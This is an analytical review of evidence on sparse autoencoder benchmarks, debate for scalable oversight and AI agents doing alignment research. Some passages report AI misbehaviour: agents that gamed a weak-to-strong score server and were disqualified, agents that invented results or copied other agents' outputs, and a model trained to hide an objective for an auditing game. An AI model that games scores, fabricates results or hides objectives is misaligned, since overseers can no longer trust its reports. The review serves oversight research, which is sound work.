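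Another set of SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench appear to have done better. In an audit of SAE benchmarks, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs with the recommended settings, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs but no TopK ones. Their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. However, Chanin paired each latent with a different true direction and averaged only over the pairs. The average used by Korznikov's group seems to include directions that the SAE had no latent left to represent, which would lower it. The two sets of scores therefore don't show whether better tuning would have helped.

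To test whether tuning explains the gap between BatchTopK and TopK, a group could tune BatchTopK on the easier data, where almost complete recovery is known to be possible. If BatchTopK's recovery then rose from 0.1% to near TopK's 99.9%, tuning accounted for most of the original gap.

### Controls with random parts

On real language models, researchers have to rely on indirect measures. Korznikov's group used three:

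- For interpretability, a language model labels a latent, and a second model uses the label to predict which of 100 texts will activate it.
- For probing, a classifier tries to detect a concept from a single latent.
- For editing, researchers change latents to alter one fact and leave others alone. For example, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

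The group tested these measures with negative controls, cases where a method should fail. It trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding some parts at or near random values. In the *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions are random and never change. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine which texts activate a latent are random and stay fixed, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and directions.

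The best control on each measure scored about as well as a fully trained SAE: 0.87 compared with 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 with 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 with 0.72 on editing.

If an SAE can easily score well without finding real concepts, good scores from several designs are weak evidence that they have found any. Suppose an SAE has a 95% chance of a good score if its latents match real concepts and a 90% chance if they don't. Good scores from five independent designs would then raise the probability that their latents match real concepts from 0.5 to only 0.57. If the 90% were 10% instead, a good score from one design would raise it to about 0.90. Hacking's biologists had better evidence because their microscopes all showed dense bodies in the same places. SAEs with the same benchmark score may have learned different latents, much as several microscopes can all give sharp pictures that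 don't match.

But the controls were only partly random, and no single one matched the trained SAE on everything. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
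| Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The interpretability test depends only on which texts activate a latent, and the encoder determines that. Both decoder controls had trained encoders, so it isn't surprising that their latents could be interpretable. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The test can therefore distinguish trained from random activation patterns, at least to some extent.

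The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov's group calculates that these latents have practically no chance of closely matching a particular concept. That seems right, but they could still have a similarity of about 0.6 with it, which may be enough for editing. This probably doesn't fully explain the editing score, because the score only fell from 0.73 to 0.68 when the group raised the required similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which leaves a learned part of about 0.31.

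Some of the apparent matches are weak evidence about SAEs. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changed and how often the others stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the controls 0.48 to 0.52. The controls matched the trained SAEs there because the trained SAEs could hardly do the task. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than their controls in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs of each SAE, the remaining comparisons are better called inconclusive than matches.

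TopK SAEs did not clearly outperform their controls on real activations either. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's better recovery is an artefact of the artificial data. But they base this on measures that they say cannot confirm that features are real. If they are right about the measures, TopK could have recovered more of Gemma's concepts than the other designs without the scores showing it.

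### One design, different seeds

Two runs of the same design can also produce different dictionaries. An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Chanin reports that Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that runs differing only in their seed shared about 30% of their features.

The other 70% of latents may still represent real concepts. If a model has far more concepts than the SAE has latents, each run may learn a different selection of them. For example, two runs that each learned a random 30% of a model's concepts would share about 30% of their latents. But the low overlap does mean that one dictionary is not a complete list of the model's concepts, and that a researcher who finds an interesting latent should check whether it appears again with another seed.

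Comparisons between designs need to account for how much dictionaries of the same design differ when trained from different seeds. If a TopK dictionary and a JumpReLU dictionary share a quarter of their latents, but two JumpReLU dictionaries share only slightly more, then the difference in design explains little of the disagreement. Korznikov's group gave all its SAEs for language models the same starting weights, which makes the scores easier to compare but could make the dictionaries look more alike than they otherwise would. In one of these SAEs, most directions were still close to their random starting points after 5% of the training. By then the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

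Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, and proposed measuring it by how similar the matched latents from two runs are. Higher consistency would make it easier for one group to check another's findings. But consistent latents could still be wrong. If an SAE has too few active latents, correlations in the data favor latents that mix features in the same kinds of ways, whatever the random seed.

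### Which benchmark results can be trusted

Developers of new designs often cite small improvements on SAEBench, a widely used collection of SAE tests, as evidence for them. Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, audited six of its measures in 2026. He asked whether a measure gives the same SAE the same score twice, whether scores rise as an SAE trains, and whether they track recovery on artificial data.

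Two measures, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), did badly. In SCR, researchers train a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as texts in which every doctor is male. They then delete the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In TPP, they delete the latents that matter most for one category, such as a profession, and check that this harms that category's classifier more than the others.

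When the tests deleted 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores both fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs at the usual setting of 10 deleted latents. With 500 deleted, SCR's correlation with recovery was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score lower. TPP had almost no correlation with recovery at its usual setting (−0.03). Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

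The other measures are sounder but not very sensitive. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each and checked which of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Only seven clearly did, and four of those measured reconstruction. For nine of the remaining 27 scores, a different variant scored best with each seed. If the best variant were random each time, we would expect this for about ten of the 27. A developer who trained each variant once and reported the best would often be reporting a difference due only to the seed.

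Reconstruction error was the most stable measure, but a stable measure can still be biased when comparing designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had already shown that when too few latents are active, wrong dictionaries can have lower reconstruction error than correct ones. In their experiments on Gemma and Llama, probing worked best with about 200 active latents, while many public SAEs have fewer than 100. If those SAEs are too sparse, comparisons of several designs at the usual settings could all share this bias.

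SAEs with equal scores can also differ greatly in content. On artificial data, a classifier using 16 latents detected single directions with more than 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, but the SAEs' recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

In the audit, Chanin estimated that two single results for probing with one latent must differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different. In the results of Korznikov's group, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored only 0.029 higher than its best control. The group averaged over three runs, which reduces noise, but the benchmark uses only five datasets and may be too insensitive to show how much training contributes.

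The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of probing based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni's group. It distinguished very different SAEs well, but was less effective at distinguishing variants of the same design. A higher score on only SCR or TPP is weak evidence that one SAE is better than another. Kantamneni's finding that eight newer designs did not significantly improve probing is much better supported, because it uses the same datasets as the most reliable measure.

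## What follows when some implementations work and others fail?

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The three researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so that the debater with the true answer would usually win and developers could use the verdicts for training. Debate has had mixed results in tests, whereas sparse autoencoders lost to simpler methods in most practical tests.

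### Two failures and two successes

Four early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. In each, judges chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for the answers and support them with short quotes. Judges had 90 seconds with the story, and some also saw the quotes, or both the quotes and the arguments. The writers had not responded to each other, so the group suspected that debate needs rebuttals. Its follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments, kept only the better half of the judges and gave them five minutes per judgement.

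In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges, who saw only what the debaters quoted. Most of the debaters came from a university debating team. Judges could ask questions and continue for as long as they liked, with a small deduction from their score. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

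Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story but used language models as debaters. On each turn, the debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote sixteen arguments, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Software marked which quotes appeared in the story.

| Experiment | Judges | Correct with debate | Correct without debate |
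|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 online workers | 72% | 73% with story and quotes, 68% with story only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | 72% | 75% with story and quotes |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 people, who also debated | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | The same pool | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
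| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 21 trained annotators | 88% | 60% unaided, 78% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | Language models | 76% | 48% unaided, 54% with consultancy |

(The figures for one-turn debate cover about half of the questions, those with the most thoroughly tested wrong answers.)

The results of the failed and successful implementations are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest. In the one-turn experiment, quotes helped the judges but arguments added nothing. Khan and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately and found that AI judges did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. Much of debate's success on these questions may therefore come from finding the relevant passages. Parrish and colleagues gave those passages to the comparison group as well, so their experiments could not measure that benefit.

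### When the judge sees everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with language models as debaters and judges. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the debaters and the judge saw the same material.

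Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but the group considers consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half of the time. Compared with a judge who answered alone, debate helped on the tasks with a hidden text, except for the weakest judge. But judges on those tasks did better when they could read the text themselves than when they judged a debate about it. On the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse, but the debaters were copies of it, so their arguments gave it little new information.

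The choice of comparison also matters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). On hard questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time with debate, 56.7% with one consultant, and 62.0% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without responding to each other. On easy questions, the figures were 82.5%, 73.5% and 82.2%. Most of debate's nine-point lead over one consultant on both sets therefore came from hearing both sides rather than from the exchange between them.

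Several newer experiments suggest that the judge's ability matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which used a set-up modelled on Kenton's, reports that more capable judges did better, while the debaters' success hardly changed with their ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that a cooperative method works better than debate, particularly when the judge is much weaker than the systems it oversees. In that method, the two systems reduce their disagreement to a simple point that the judge can check.

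Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of debater and judge models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and changed it by +1.4 and −0.2 points for the other two. Judging by the reported p-values, the 95% confidence intervals for those two pairs end below 5 points, so these are negative results for anyone who needs a gain of at least 5 points.

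For people, the best evidence without a hidden text comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about an unfamiliar topic in science or technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not improve accuracy.

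The experiment shows that debate moved people away from false beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that debate led them to true ones. The judges started below 50%, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would also have raised their accuracy. The two percentages match a group of 92 judges, which would put the 95% interval for their final accuracy at about 48% to 68%. With AI judges, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not significant.

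These experiments all measure how accurate the verdicts are, but the original proposal was to train models on the verdicts. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that such training makes a model less likely to earn rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes. That is a different measure of success, so we can't simply count this result with the others.

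### What changed between the failures and the successes

The 2022 failures differ from the successes of Michael's and Khan's groups in at least five ways:

| What changed | Failures | Successes | Evidence on whether it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the story | 90 seconds or 5 minutes | Only the debaters' quotes | Debate beat unaided judges more reliably when a text was hidden, according to Kenton and colleagues |
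| Comparison | Story and quotes | Consultancy or no help | The size of the gain depends heavily on it |
| Length | One or two turns | Three rounds, or as many as the judge wanted | Extra rounds did not improve AI judges' accuracy in Khan's or Kenton's tests |
| Questions from the judge | None | Allowed in some or all debates | Human judges were equally accurate with and without them, according to Khan and colleagues |
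| Debaters | Freelance writers | Trained debaters, or a model's most persuasive arguments | No direct test with the same judges and comparison |

Michael and colleagues suspected that longer debates, questions from the judge and hiding the story from the judge had all helped. Later results make debate length and judge questions less likely explanations, although the tests of length used AI judges. The effect of access to the story can't be separated from the effect of the choice of comparison, because both changed at once. A judge who can search the story and already has the best quotes has less to gain from any method. The debaters' skill also remains a possible explanation.

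### Three readings of a split record

Success may depend on a condition that the groups had not identified. For debate, that condition might be a text that only the debaters can quote. Kenton's results fit this, but Carro's participants and three of Elasky's pairs benefited without such a text. A broader condition, that the debaters know something the judge doesn't and the judge can check it, fits more of the results. But a condition that fits is easy to find after the fact. It is much more convincing if someone states it in advance and it correctly predicts new results, or if one group can turn its own success into a failure by changing only that condition.

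In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They propose this condition as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairs of critic and judge. Debate helped in three of these, and there are ten ways to choose three pairs out of five, so a measure with no bearing on success would have a one-in-ten chance of ranking those three highest. They considered at least three measures of ability, and if these are unrelated, the chance that at least one would fit by luck is about 27%. Predicting the outcomes for two more pairs before running them would be a better test.

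Some groups may also have done the work badly. Evidence for this would be a failed positive control, success after a bug is fixed, or one group succeeding in every setting while another fails in all of them. For debate, a careless laboratory is an unlikely explanation, because Samuel Bowman co-authored both 2022 papers and both early successes. The debaters may still have differed in skill. In Michael's experiment, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for human debaters. But the proposal is only supposed to work with skilled debaters, so weak debaters are both a fault in the attempt and a condition under which the proposal should fail.

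The remaining explanation is that chance and selective reporting produced the split. In Michael's experiment, chance could easily have made debate appear to succeed with human debaters and fail with GPT-4. Debate led consultancy by 10 points with human debaters and trailed it by 2 points with GPT-4. But there were only 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4, so that result is inconclusive, with a 95% interval from about 15 points worse for debate to 10 points better. The 12-point gap between the two comparisons is itself uncertain by about 16 points either way, so it isn't good evidence that the type of debater mattered.

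If chance explains why some implementations worked and others failed, the results should vary no more than their sampling errors predict, and the successes should shrink when the same groups repeat them with new questions. Selective reporting can make one success in five attempts look like strong evidence. The sign of it is that there were more attempts than published results.

Chance can't explain all the debate results. Khan's judges, both people and models, scored 28 points higher with debate than with no help. Kenton's group, using different models and texts, also found that debate helped when judges couldn't see the text. But chance could explain some of the smaller effects. Carro's group ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges, and GPT-5.2's improvement had a p-value of 0.044. If debate made no difference, about two in forty experiments would produce a p-value that low, unless the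 group had already corrected for the number of tests.

### The crossed test

Two groups that disagree can learn more from a crossed test, in which each group's method is run in the other's setting. In an invented example, Group A reports that debate raises judges' accuracy by 15 points, and Group B reports no gain. Group A uses long debates and hides the source text. Group B uses short debates and lets the judge read the text. They agree on one measure and one baseline, then run the two missing combinations:

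| Gain in accuracy (points) | Hidden text | Visible text |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's long debates | 15 | 1 |
| Group B's short debates | 14 | 0 |

Hiding the text adds 14 points to the gain with either method, while the long debates add only 1 point in either setting. The groups disagreed because their settings differed, and Group B's method was about as good as Group A's.

The crossed test could also have come out like this:

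| Gain in accuracy (points) | Hidden text | Visible text |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's long debates | 15 | 14 |
| Group B's short debates | 1 | 0 |

Here the method causes the difference in results, and Group B could have succeeded in its own setting by using long debates. The original reports, 15 and 0, are the same in both tables, so the groups could not tell from them which table is true.

If both new combinations had produced a gain of 0, neither the method nor the setting alone would explain the success, because debate would need both long exchanges and a hidden text. If both had produced a gain of 15, debate would fail only with short exchanges and a visible text.

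Real results would be less tidy. If each gain is measured from 100 judgements with debate and 100 without, and accuracy is around 70%, the estimated effect of the setting is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. With 400 of each, it is uncertain by about 6. Testing whether the method's effect depends on the setting takes even more data. Disputes often end before anyone has run these comparisons. For example, in the argument over steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the replies compared new scores for SAEs with old scores for competing methods.

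Kenton's group ran part of a crossed test for debate, using two versions of a set of hard science questions. Only the debaters saw an expert's explanation of the answer in one version, and nobody saw it in the other. The explanation also made the questions much easier for the debaters, so the versions differed in more than what the judge could see.

A fuller test would take fairly little work, because Parrish and colleagues released 2,944 arguments with their quotes, and Khan's group released its code. Someone could show Parrish's arguments to judges who cannot see the story, and new debates generated with Khan's method to judges who can read it for five minutes. In each setting, a comparison group should see the quotes without the arguments. If both methods help judges who cannot see the story, but no more than the quotes alone do, then the debaters help by finding evidence. If Khan's debates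 help more than the quotes alone in both settings and Parrish's arguments don't, the quality of the arguments is the better explanation.

### Improvements that stayed at home

An older example comes from research on the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By 2021, researchers had published many modifications that improved results in their own experiments, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 40 modifications in one codebase with one training recipe. Most of the reported gains disappeared or were no larger than the differences between runs with different random seeds.

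One suggested explanation is that the modifications may help only in the limited settings where their inventors tested them, or depend on details that other implementations lack. That would be a hidden condition, but selective reporting would produce the same pattern. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it didn't repeat the modifications in their original codebases with new seeds. If a gain reappeared there, it would depend on the setting, but if it vanished there too, it was probably luck. Using the same recipe for every modification also puts those that need different settings at a disadvantage.

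*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) describes a similar test of 20 newer modifications. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, only two passed a strict correction for the number of comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of these two was unstable for all three seeds, and each run broke down at a similar point. These failures look much more like the result of a condition, in this case model size, than of chance.

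### Why the average can mislead

Averaging conflicting results is common, but it can hide a split between implementations that work and those that don't. Suppose eight groups measure how much debate improves accuracy, each with a standard error of 2 points, and find gains of 16, 14, 14, 12, 2, 0, 0 and −2. The average is 7, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 13.4. A summary could truthfully say that debate significantly improves accuracy by 7 points, although no group found a gain between 2 and 12.

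The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average gain, but a group planning a ninth attempt also needs to know how much the true gain varies between settings, which statisticians call between-study variation. The variance of the eight results is about 58. Sampling error accounts for 4 of that (the standard error squared), which leaves 54, so the true gains have a standard deviation of about 7.4 points.

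A prediction interval estimates where the true gain in a new, comparable setting is likely to be. It combines the between-study variation with the uncertainty about the average:

prediction interval = average ± *t* × √(between-study variance + squared standard error of the average)

With eight results, *t* is about 2.36, and the standard error of the average is 2.7. The interval is 7 ± 18.6, or about −12 to 26. The ninth group might therefore see a large gain, no gain or a loss, even though the average is significantly above zero. More judgements per group would make each result more precise but leave this interval almost as wide, because most of its width comes from real differences between settings.

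The usual formula assumes the true gains follow a bell curve, which these eight plainly don't. Suppose the four high results all come from groups that hid the text from their judges, and the four low ones from groups that didn't. The averages are 14 and 0, and the variation within each set is no larger than sampling error would produce. A ninth group that knows whether its judges can see the text can use the average for its own condition instead of the overall average of 7, but it should be more cautious if someone chose to split the results this way only after seeing them.

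The overall average also depends on how many groups test each setting. If eight more groups hid the text and each found a gain of 14 points, the average would rise from 7 to 10.5, but debate would be no more useful to anyone whose judges can read the text.

Even this calculation can't yet be applied to the real debate experiments, because their gains are relative to different baselines. Khan's human judges gained 28 points over no help but only 10 over consultancy, and the gain over consultancy is the one comparable to the 10 points that Michael's group found for human debaters.

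## How should several implementations be commissioned, and can AI agents supply them?

Most of the attempts discussed so far were made separately, so readers had to work out afterwards what the groups shared and whether they had tested the same claim. Someone who commissions several implementations can settle much of this beforehand. AI agents have also made commissioning cheaper because they can write the code and run the experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that nine agents had achieved far more with weak-to-strong training in five days than two of its researchers had in seven, though attempts by nine agents are not necessarily independent of one another.

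### What to settle before anyone starts

Suppose an organiser wants to test the confidence loss, one of the proposed changes to weak-to-strong training, at the large compute gap where it originally succeeded. The organiser should first write down the claim and the results that would count against it. The claim might be that on language classification tasks, when the student's training compute is at least 10,000 times the teacher's, the confidence loss raises the performance gap recovered (PGR) by at least 0.1 over plain fine-tuning. An attempt counts against this claim if the whole confidence interval for its gain lies below 0.1. Writing this down in advance prevents anyone from deciding, after seeing a gain of 0.04, that any gain would have been a success.

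The organiser must next choose a common measure. Teams will tune their methods towards the scores they can see, so the organiser should keep some test questions hidden. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes five runs in which AI agents repeatedly improved a program for Quran recitation data. All five programs had a higher error score on hidden data than on the data the agents could see, and in one run the score was 0.045 on the visible data and 0.588 on the hidden data. The program with the lowest error on the visible data had the second-lowest on the hidden data. Hidden questions don't reveal a flaw in the common measure, so each team should also report a measure of its own.

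The teams can choose their own models, data, code and settings, but they may still make the same choices, for example by all picking the most popular open model. To prevent this, the organiser can ask for short plans, use them to fill in an overlap table, and ask some teams to change a part that everyone shares.

Deciding how much to tell the teams about earlier work is harder. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that agents reproduced results more accurately when they had the original paper, but that access to it made them weaker as independent checks. One solution is to give one team the original paper and code and ask it to reproduce the published success, while the others receive only the claim and the measure. If only the first team succeeds, the success probably depends on something in the original implementation.

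Each team should then run a positive control before it tests the claim. For the confidence loss, the control is to check that a student with plain fine-tuning outperforms its teacher, as it has for several groups. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) uses a similar rule in a system of AI agents that re-examines published papers. The agents can't try alternative analyses until one of them has reproduced the paper's original estimate.

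Finally, teams should work apart until they have all filed their first results, including the code, data and trained models. Telling AI agents to work apart may not be enough. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents that were not isolated found other agents' outputs and copied them. After all the teams have filed, they can look for mistakes in each other's work and run crossed tests wherever their results disagree.

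### A few well-tuned attempts or many shallow ones?

The same budget might pay for thirty quick attempts or three thorough ones. Suppose a quick attempt at a sound idea succeeds 10% of the time and a thorough one 60%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that every attempt at a sound idea fails is about 0.04 for thirty quick attempts (0.9³⁰) and 0.06 for three thorough ones (0.4³). On these figures, the quick attempts are slightly more informative.

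But the 10% could be an average over two kinds of sound idea. Perhaps half of sound ideas succeed in a fifth of quick attempts, and the other half never work without long tuning. Thirty quick attempts at a sound idea would then all fail about half the time. Someone who started at even odds would still think the idea had a 33% chance of being sound after thirty failures. If thorough attempts succeed 60% of the time for both kinds, three failed thorough attempts would leave a 6% chance.

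Many quick attempts also produce more false successes. If each attempt at an unsound idea has a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is 14% with three attempts and 79% with thirty. Tuning an attempt for a long time can raise its chance of a false success, but hidden test questions will catch much of this effect.

Three thorough attempts cover only three designs, and in the many-analysts studies the choice of design could reverse a result. It therefore seems sensible to spend a small part of the budget on quick trials of many designs, to find out which choices matter. The teams can then tune three or four designs that differ in those choices, and give the baseline the same amount of tuning. Failures in the quick trials should count as inconclusive.

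### Four teams looking for a hidden objective

Anthropic gave four human teams the same alignment problem in its 2025 auditing game. It trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked the teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, while the others also had access to its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data.

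Anthropic had planted the objective, so it knew the fourth team had missed something that was there. A single failure is weak evidence that missing access was the cause, though that is the obvious explanation. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. Anthropic could have separated the effects of access and skill by using a second model, giving the fourth team its weights and data and withholding them from one of the other teams.

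If all four teams had worked without the weights and data, they might all have failed. Four failures by competent teams would then have looked like good evidence that auditors can't find hidden objectives, even though all four had worked under the same restriction.

### When the analysts are AI agents

The finance study with 164 teams took the equivalent of about 27 years of work, which is one reason such studies are rare. AI agents can analyse the same data in hours. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four language models to run almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the red-card data. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate and left the other choices free. An AI auditor then read the full record of each run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. The remaining analyses still varied about as much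 as those of human teams, and for one dataset they disagreed on the direction of the effect.

The results also depended on which model Bertran and colleagues used and how they described the agent's role. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible in the prompt made only a modest difference. But some prompts told agents to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and the most extreme of these raised the share of supporting analyses by 34 to 66 percentage points compared with the sceptical prompt. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with the most extreme prompt, which reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. An organiser who asks agents to "show that this method works" could therefore bias every attempt in the same direction, so the prompt should be neutral and public.

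In early trials, some agents recalled the published red-card result instead of analysing the data. Agents that implement a well-known alignment idea will often have been trained on the original paper, so withholding it may not make them independent of it.

Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents six questions about trading in a large American stock fund, following the design of the human finance study. This cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The agents again disagreed, mostly because they differed on a few defensible choices. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by almost 5%.

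The agents' methods varied less than the human teams' did. All 150 agents used the same standard method to fit a trend line, and none tried the relative-change approach that 58% of the human teams had used. The wording of the instructions may have contributed. The agents' choices also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet chose one kind of statistic and every agent running Claude Opus chose another, so using fifty Opus agents instead of one added no variety on this decision.

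Models from another company make different choices, but they don't necessarily vary more among themselves. In a check, 34 of 35 OpenAI Codex agents counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers.

Gao and Xiao also let the agents review each other's work. After the review, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. The agents then read the five top-rated reports, and the spread fell by 80 to 99% among agents that had settled on the same kind of measure. This looks more like imitation than agreement about the right method. On the question about volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a convincing argument for either measure, most switches should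 have gone in one direction.

### Recording what the agents did

With hundreds of attempts, someone also has to find out how they differ. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built a tool that uses language models to read the code and report of each analysis and list its choices. They applied it to 204 of Bertran's red-card analyses and 19 by the original human teams. The tool found 317 points at which analyses could make different choices, but only 17 were both common and seriously contested.

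The reports were a poor guide to the code. The tool could recover only about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams' from the text alone. Between 7 and 9% of decisions were in the code but nowhere in the report. That figure is uncertain, since it roughly doubled in one comparison when Balaji and colleagues used a different model to read the analyses. A fixed checklist would also have missed many decisions, since about a third of those extracted did not fit any of the 21 categories in the checklist Bertran's group had used.

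This is a good reason for an organiser to collect the code as well as a written description. Two attempts may disagree because of choices that nobody thought to put on a form.

### Nine agents on weak-to-strong training

In the studies above, the agents mostly analysed existing data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents an open alignment problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, tried to improve weak-to-strong training with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. The models' task was to judge which of two chat answers people would prefer. Each agent could propose ideas, train models and submit predictions to a server that returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

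Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They could invent methods, while the two authors were tuning existing ones. They could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were selecting methods on the same test questions that produced the final score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a validation set. Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways the authors had not predicted. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

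A better test is whether the ideas work on tasks the agents had not optimised for. Wen's group applied two of the most successful ideas to judging mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, and its code score was still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The other idea reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in code. It relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics.

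The nine agents' attempts were not independent, because the agents used the same underlying model, teacher, student and dataset, started with the same helper code, and shared findings and programs throughout. Each had its own vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Nine agents that Wen's group ran without these directions soon converged on a few ideas, especially training the student on its own predictions. Their best PGR was almost three times the human baseline, but well below 0.97.

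Sharing makes sense when agents are searching for a good method, because one agent can build on another's progress and a single success is enough if someone confirms it separately. But it makes failures much harder to interpret when the purpose is to test an idea. If all nine agents had failed, the cause could have been a fault in the helper code or an early discouraging post on the forum.

Agents do have one advantage in telling a bad idea from a bad attempt. Wen and colleagues point out that a search based only on scores may drop an idea because its training became unstable, whereas an agent can read the training logs, fix the settings and try again. The logs also record every failed run. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that the AI safety group Arcadia Impact has begun using logs from its own agents to classify their failures.

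### Was the production trial just a bad attempt?

Wen's group also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect the problem was their attempt rather than the idea.

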